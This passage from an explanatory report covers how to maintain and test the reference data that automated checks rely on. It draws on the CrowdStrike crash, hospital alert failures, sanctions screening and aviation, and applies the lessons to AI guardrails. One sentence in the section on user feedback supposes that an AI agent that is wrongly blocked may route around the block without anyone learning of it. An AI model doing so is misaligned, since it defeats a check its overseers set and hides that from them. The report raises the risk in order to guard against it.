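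Before each release, CrowdStrike used a program to check the new file against the definition, which listed 21 fields, and the file passed. A check can't find an error in the data if it relies on the same wrong assumption. Loading the file onto one computer running the real software would have revealed the error, because the crash came the next time Windows reported the kind of activity the pattern described. According to CrowdStrike's *Falcon Content Update Preliminary Post Incident Report*, the company relied instead on its tests from before the first release in March, the checking program and the success of earlier files.

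This was another connection fault. The new pattern may have described an attack well, but the software could not read it. The case also shows that data can bypass the tests that apply to software. CrowdStrike puts each new version of Falcon through Microsoft's certification tests, along with the data files current at the time, but later data files reach the same software without going through those tests again. An AI guardrail has the same weakness if its developers test each new version of the code but let a new reference table load automatically without testing it.

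By 29 July, about 99% of the Windows computers that normally connect to CrowdStrike were online again. The company corrected the number of fields and made the software check how many values it has before reading one. It also wrote tests that put a specific value in every field.

### Staged release and rollback

CrowdStrike also changed how it sends out data. CrowdStrike (2024) announced that each update would start with a "canary" release to a small number of computers. If nothing goes wrong there, the update moves to a larger group, and then to the next. The company waits after each step and collects measurements from the computers. If it finds a problem, it restores the previous version. Customers can also choose when and where they receive these updates.

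The waiting adds to the delay D, though not necessarily by much. If an update passes through four groups of computers with a four-hour wait between groups, the last group gets it 12 hours late. With two new entries a day, those computers are missing one more entry on average. In the CrowdStrike case, even a short first stage would probably have been enough to catch the fault, since the affected computers crashed so soon.

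For some data, such as the sanctions listing that MidFirst missed, a 12-hour delay is too long. An operator could send urgent additions separately, in a small file with a fixed, well-tested format, while the full table goes through the stages. Aviation authorities similarly announce a broken beacon by official notice instead of waiting for the next 28-day cycle.

Staged release is also much better at finding faults that cause noticeable problems than faults that don't. CrowdStrike expects it to limit the damage from crashes, surges in false alarms and slow performance. A table that had lost half its rows would cause none of these, and would pass through every stage with fewer alerts than before. The operator therefore has to run tests with known answers at each stage as well as watch for problems.

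Rolling back is also risky, because the previous version lacks everything the new one added. A bank that restores yesterday's sanctions list stops screening for the people added today. The bank needs to reload those names separately and confirm that the checker finds them.

### Practices with measured results

The hospital group Partners HealthCare used a form of staged release in which new and revised alerts ran silently for at least two weeks before staff saw them. The software recorded when each alert would have appeared, and analysts compared the counts with what they expected and read some of the patients' records. All 248 alerts had already passed formal tests, but analysts found a malfunction or significant room for improvement in 92 of them during the silent run. The group found problems in 45 alerts just after switching them on, nearly all caused by moving them into the live system.

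The operator of an AI guardrail could do the same with a new reference table. The guardrail would keep using the old table for its decisions while the new one was tested on the same cases, and staff would read the cases where the results differed. In the Brenavil example, these would include every renewal that the new table would block because of its higher grade for Teldizole. This method only shows what an update changes, so it can't reveal an error that is in both tables.

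Evidence also supports counting alerts, though most of the changes it flags are harmless. Partners' automatic monitor flagged 128 changes in alert patterns in less than a year. Analysts reviewed 97 of them and had to correct five alerts. The control charts in Oregon would have led to 62 investigations for four known malfunctions. On these figures, an operator should expect roughly 15 to 20 investigations for each confirmed fault. That seems worth the effort, because the method can catch an alert that suddenly stops firing even when no user complains.

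Users' comments reveal many faults that alert counts miss, but they rarely reveal that an alert should have appeared and didn't. They may be even less informative for an AI guardrail, because an agent that is wrongly blocked may try another way to finish the task without anyone learning of the block. Operators should therefore log every refusal and have staff read a sample.

Somebody also has to follow up each report. Apparently nobody at CHC, the helicopter company, followed up the 2013 message about missing islands. A report should stay open until somebody has repeated the case on the running checker and got the right answer.

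All these studies counted the faults that a method found. None compared hospitals that used the method with hospitals that did not, so they can't show how many injuries it prevents.

### What experts recommend

Most other advice on maintaining alerts comes from expert opinion. The largest collection comes from a Delphi study, in which experts rate a list of proposals over several rounds until they largely agree. Wright, Ash and colleagues began with 72 practices from the literature, interviews and earlier research. In the first round, 28 experts helped cut the list to 47. In the second, 25 experts rated how important and feasible each practice was. The practices cover the whole life of an alert, including its design, testing and monitoring, as well as the people in charge.

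The experts did not expect every hospital to follow all 47, because many lack the money and staff. The most robust methods require a data warehouse, which is a central store of records from the hospital's different systems. They also pointed out that hospitals share responsibility for alerts with the companies that sell the record software.

Agreement among 25 specialists is a reasonable guide to where to start, but it doesn't show that the practices work, because the study did not test whether hospitals that follow them have fewer malfunctions. The study is also not independent of the hospital evidence described earlier, since many of the same researchers collected the 68 malfunctions.

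In the Brigham study, Wright, Hickman and colleagues matched each of their recommendations to the faults it might have prevented. For the amiodarone alert, they recommended a reliable way to tell the alert team about new codes, and software that shows which rules a code change will affect. For the lead-test alert, they recommended that someone other than the rule's builder test it. For the antiplatelet alert, they recommended that hospitals monitor the outside services their rules depend on. These recommendations fit the faults well, but the researchers chose them after they knew what had gone wrong.

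The software that traces code changes deserves priority because it addresses connection faults, the most common faults in the table. It needs a record of every rule and the codes, lists and services each rule uses. When the pharmacy replaces code 7725 with 9031, the software searches the record, finds the interaction row for Brenavil and Teldizole, and holds the change until somebody updates the row. Wright, Ai and colleagues want suppliers to build such tools into their products.

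Similar evidence supports naming an owner for each table or rule. Al Wahsh and colleagues report that the Mayo Clinic team recommended that clinical departments take ownership of alerts after finding one that its own expert panel did not recognise. People who propose a new alert there must also report on its value within three months of its launch. Each owner also needs a deputy, as the flu vaccine alert in Oregon showed when its analyst was on leave. Somebody also has to own the connections between tables, because the link between the Brigham's drug codes and its alert rules could still have broken if each had had a careful owner.

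### Test cases that run from end to end

An end-to-end test follows the same path as a real case. For the Brenavil check, the clinic would create a dummy patient who takes Teldizole, have the AI assistant propose a renewal of Brenavil, and confirm that a doctor receives the blocked request. This would take longer than looking up the row in the table, but it would show whether the assistant calls the checker and whether the codes match.

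The evidence for such tests is mostly indirect, because the collection of 68 hospital malfunctions largely left out faults that testers caught before an alert went live. Starling's case is stronger evidence, since a single dummy customer would almost certainly have exposed the fault.

The past failures suggest which cases to include:

- A randomly chosen entry from the official source, not from the operator's copy. This can reveal a filter like Starling's or an import that stopped early.
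- The newest entry in the official source. This can reveal a delay, or a feed that has quietly stopped.
- A new record that uses a recently changed code. Old patient records would have passed at the Brigham, because they still contained code 40.
- A harmless case that the checker should allow. This can reveal faults like the empty drug classes, which set off alerts for everyone.
- Cases just either side of each limit, such as refunds after 14 and 15 days.

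Random tests are good at finding large faults and poor at finding small ones. If a share s of the entries is missing, the chance that at least one of n random tests reveals it is:

chance of discovery = 1 − (1 − s)^n

Suppose the import of a 40,000-row table stops at row 25,000, leaving 37.5% of the rows missing. Ten random tests have a 99% chance of finding the fault. If only one row is missing, ten tests a day would take about 11 years on average to find it. To catch small losses, software should compare every row in the running checker with the source. This is easy for a sanctions list, which has structured entries, but much harder for a refund policy written in prose.

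A similar calculation shows how many rows to check for errors in the facts themselves. A pharmacist can compare a random sample of rows with the drug labels they came from. If all 59 rows in a sample are correct, the operator can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the table's rows are wrong. Showing that fewer than 1% are wrong takes 299 rows with no errors. This check can't find pairs that are missing from the table, so the pharmacist should also take a sample of labels and check that their warnings appear in the table.

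### Sources and expiry dates on entries

An operator can store three more facts with each entry: the passage that supports it, the date when somebody last confirmed it, and the date by which somebody must confirm it again. The passage lets a reviewer check the entry in minutes. The deadline means that an entry nobody has reviewed in time produces a message instead of simply staying in use.

Aviation puts a single expiry date on the whole navigation database, which suits data that everyone replaces together. A table whose entries change at different rates needs different dates for different entries. For example, a company might confirm its refund limit every month and its head office address once a year.

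An expiry date only marks when somebody should check an entry again. If a shop's refund rule expires in December and the policy changes on 1 June, the rule is wrong for six months even though it hasn't expired. Expiry dates therefore work best as a backup for notices sent whenever the source changes. They also create work, and a reviewer with 500 expired entries may extend all the dates without reading the entries.

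A checker should record the date of the newest change in its data as well as the date of the last successful download. Since January 2026, a bank could have downloaded the closed British sanctions list every night without an error. If its software recorded only the download date, the data would always look one day old.

Some lists can go longer than others without new entries before the operator should be concerned. If a list gains an average of two entries a day at random, the chance of a week with none is e^(−14), or less than one in a million, so a week without entries almost certainly means the feed is broken. But governments often add names in batches. If batches come about once a week at random, 37% of weeks will have none, and even four weeks in a row will have none about 2% of the time. The operator should look at the longest past gaps before choosing a limit. Operators wouldn't have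 to guess if publishers announced when they had nothing to publish, as aviation authorities must.

### What a guardrail should do when its data expire

A guardrail that finds its data out of date can block every action that depends on them, give a warning and carry on, or pass the cases to a person. At the clinic, each response to an expired interaction table would have a different cost:

| Response | Benefit | Cost |
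|---|---|---|
| Block all renewals | No renewal depends on old data | Patients run out of medicines, even if nothing about their drugs has changed |
| Warn and continue | Patients get their medicines on time | Staff get used to the warning, and new dangers still get through |
| Pass all renewals to a person | Somebody can check a current source | Reviews take staff time, and urgent cases wait in the queue |

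Blocking is safest only if waiting does little harm. A refund can usually wait a day, but a patient who runs out of a blood thinner may get a clot. The British flight-plan failure shows how much disruption a system can cause by stopping everything because of a doubt about one item.

Warnings are easy to issue, but they only work if somebody reads them. If an AI agent works alone, there may be nobody reading its log, in which case a warning has the same effect as allowing the action.

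Passing cases to a person works while there are few of them. If the clinic handles 300 renewals a day and each takes four minutes to check, an expired table creates 20 hours of extra work a day. Reviewers under that pressure would probably start to approve renewals without checking them. At Vanquis, a similar backlog delayed a correct sanctions alert for eight days.

All three responses are less burdensome if the guardrail applies them only where they matter. Ordinary software can often compare the latest official documents with the edition behind the old table and list what has changed. If the changes involve 12 drugs, only renewals for patients on those drugs need a pharmacist, and the rest can go ahead. Under American rules, a crew flying with an expired navigation database likewise checks only the waypoints on its own route.

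If the guardrail can't reach the official source, it has no such list. It could then block or escalate the actions that would do the most harm if the data were wrong, and allow the others for a limited time. Expiry is easier to handle where the table lists permissions, such as the products that the AI may renew, because the AI loses the permission and a doctor does the renewal, as before the AI was introduced.

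The refresh arithmetic can help set the time limit. If entries change once a year on average, ten days without an update make at most another 2.7% of them out of date. That delay may be acceptable for a table of minor interactions but would be far too long for sanctions data.

The operator should choose the response in advance, write it into the software and rehearse it. Without a rehearsed plan, staff can lose hours, as the engineers did before they called the manufacturer of the British flight-plan software. To rehearse, the operator can load a table with an old date into a test copy of the guardrail, send it a few ordinary cases and a few dangerous ones, and check who gets a message.
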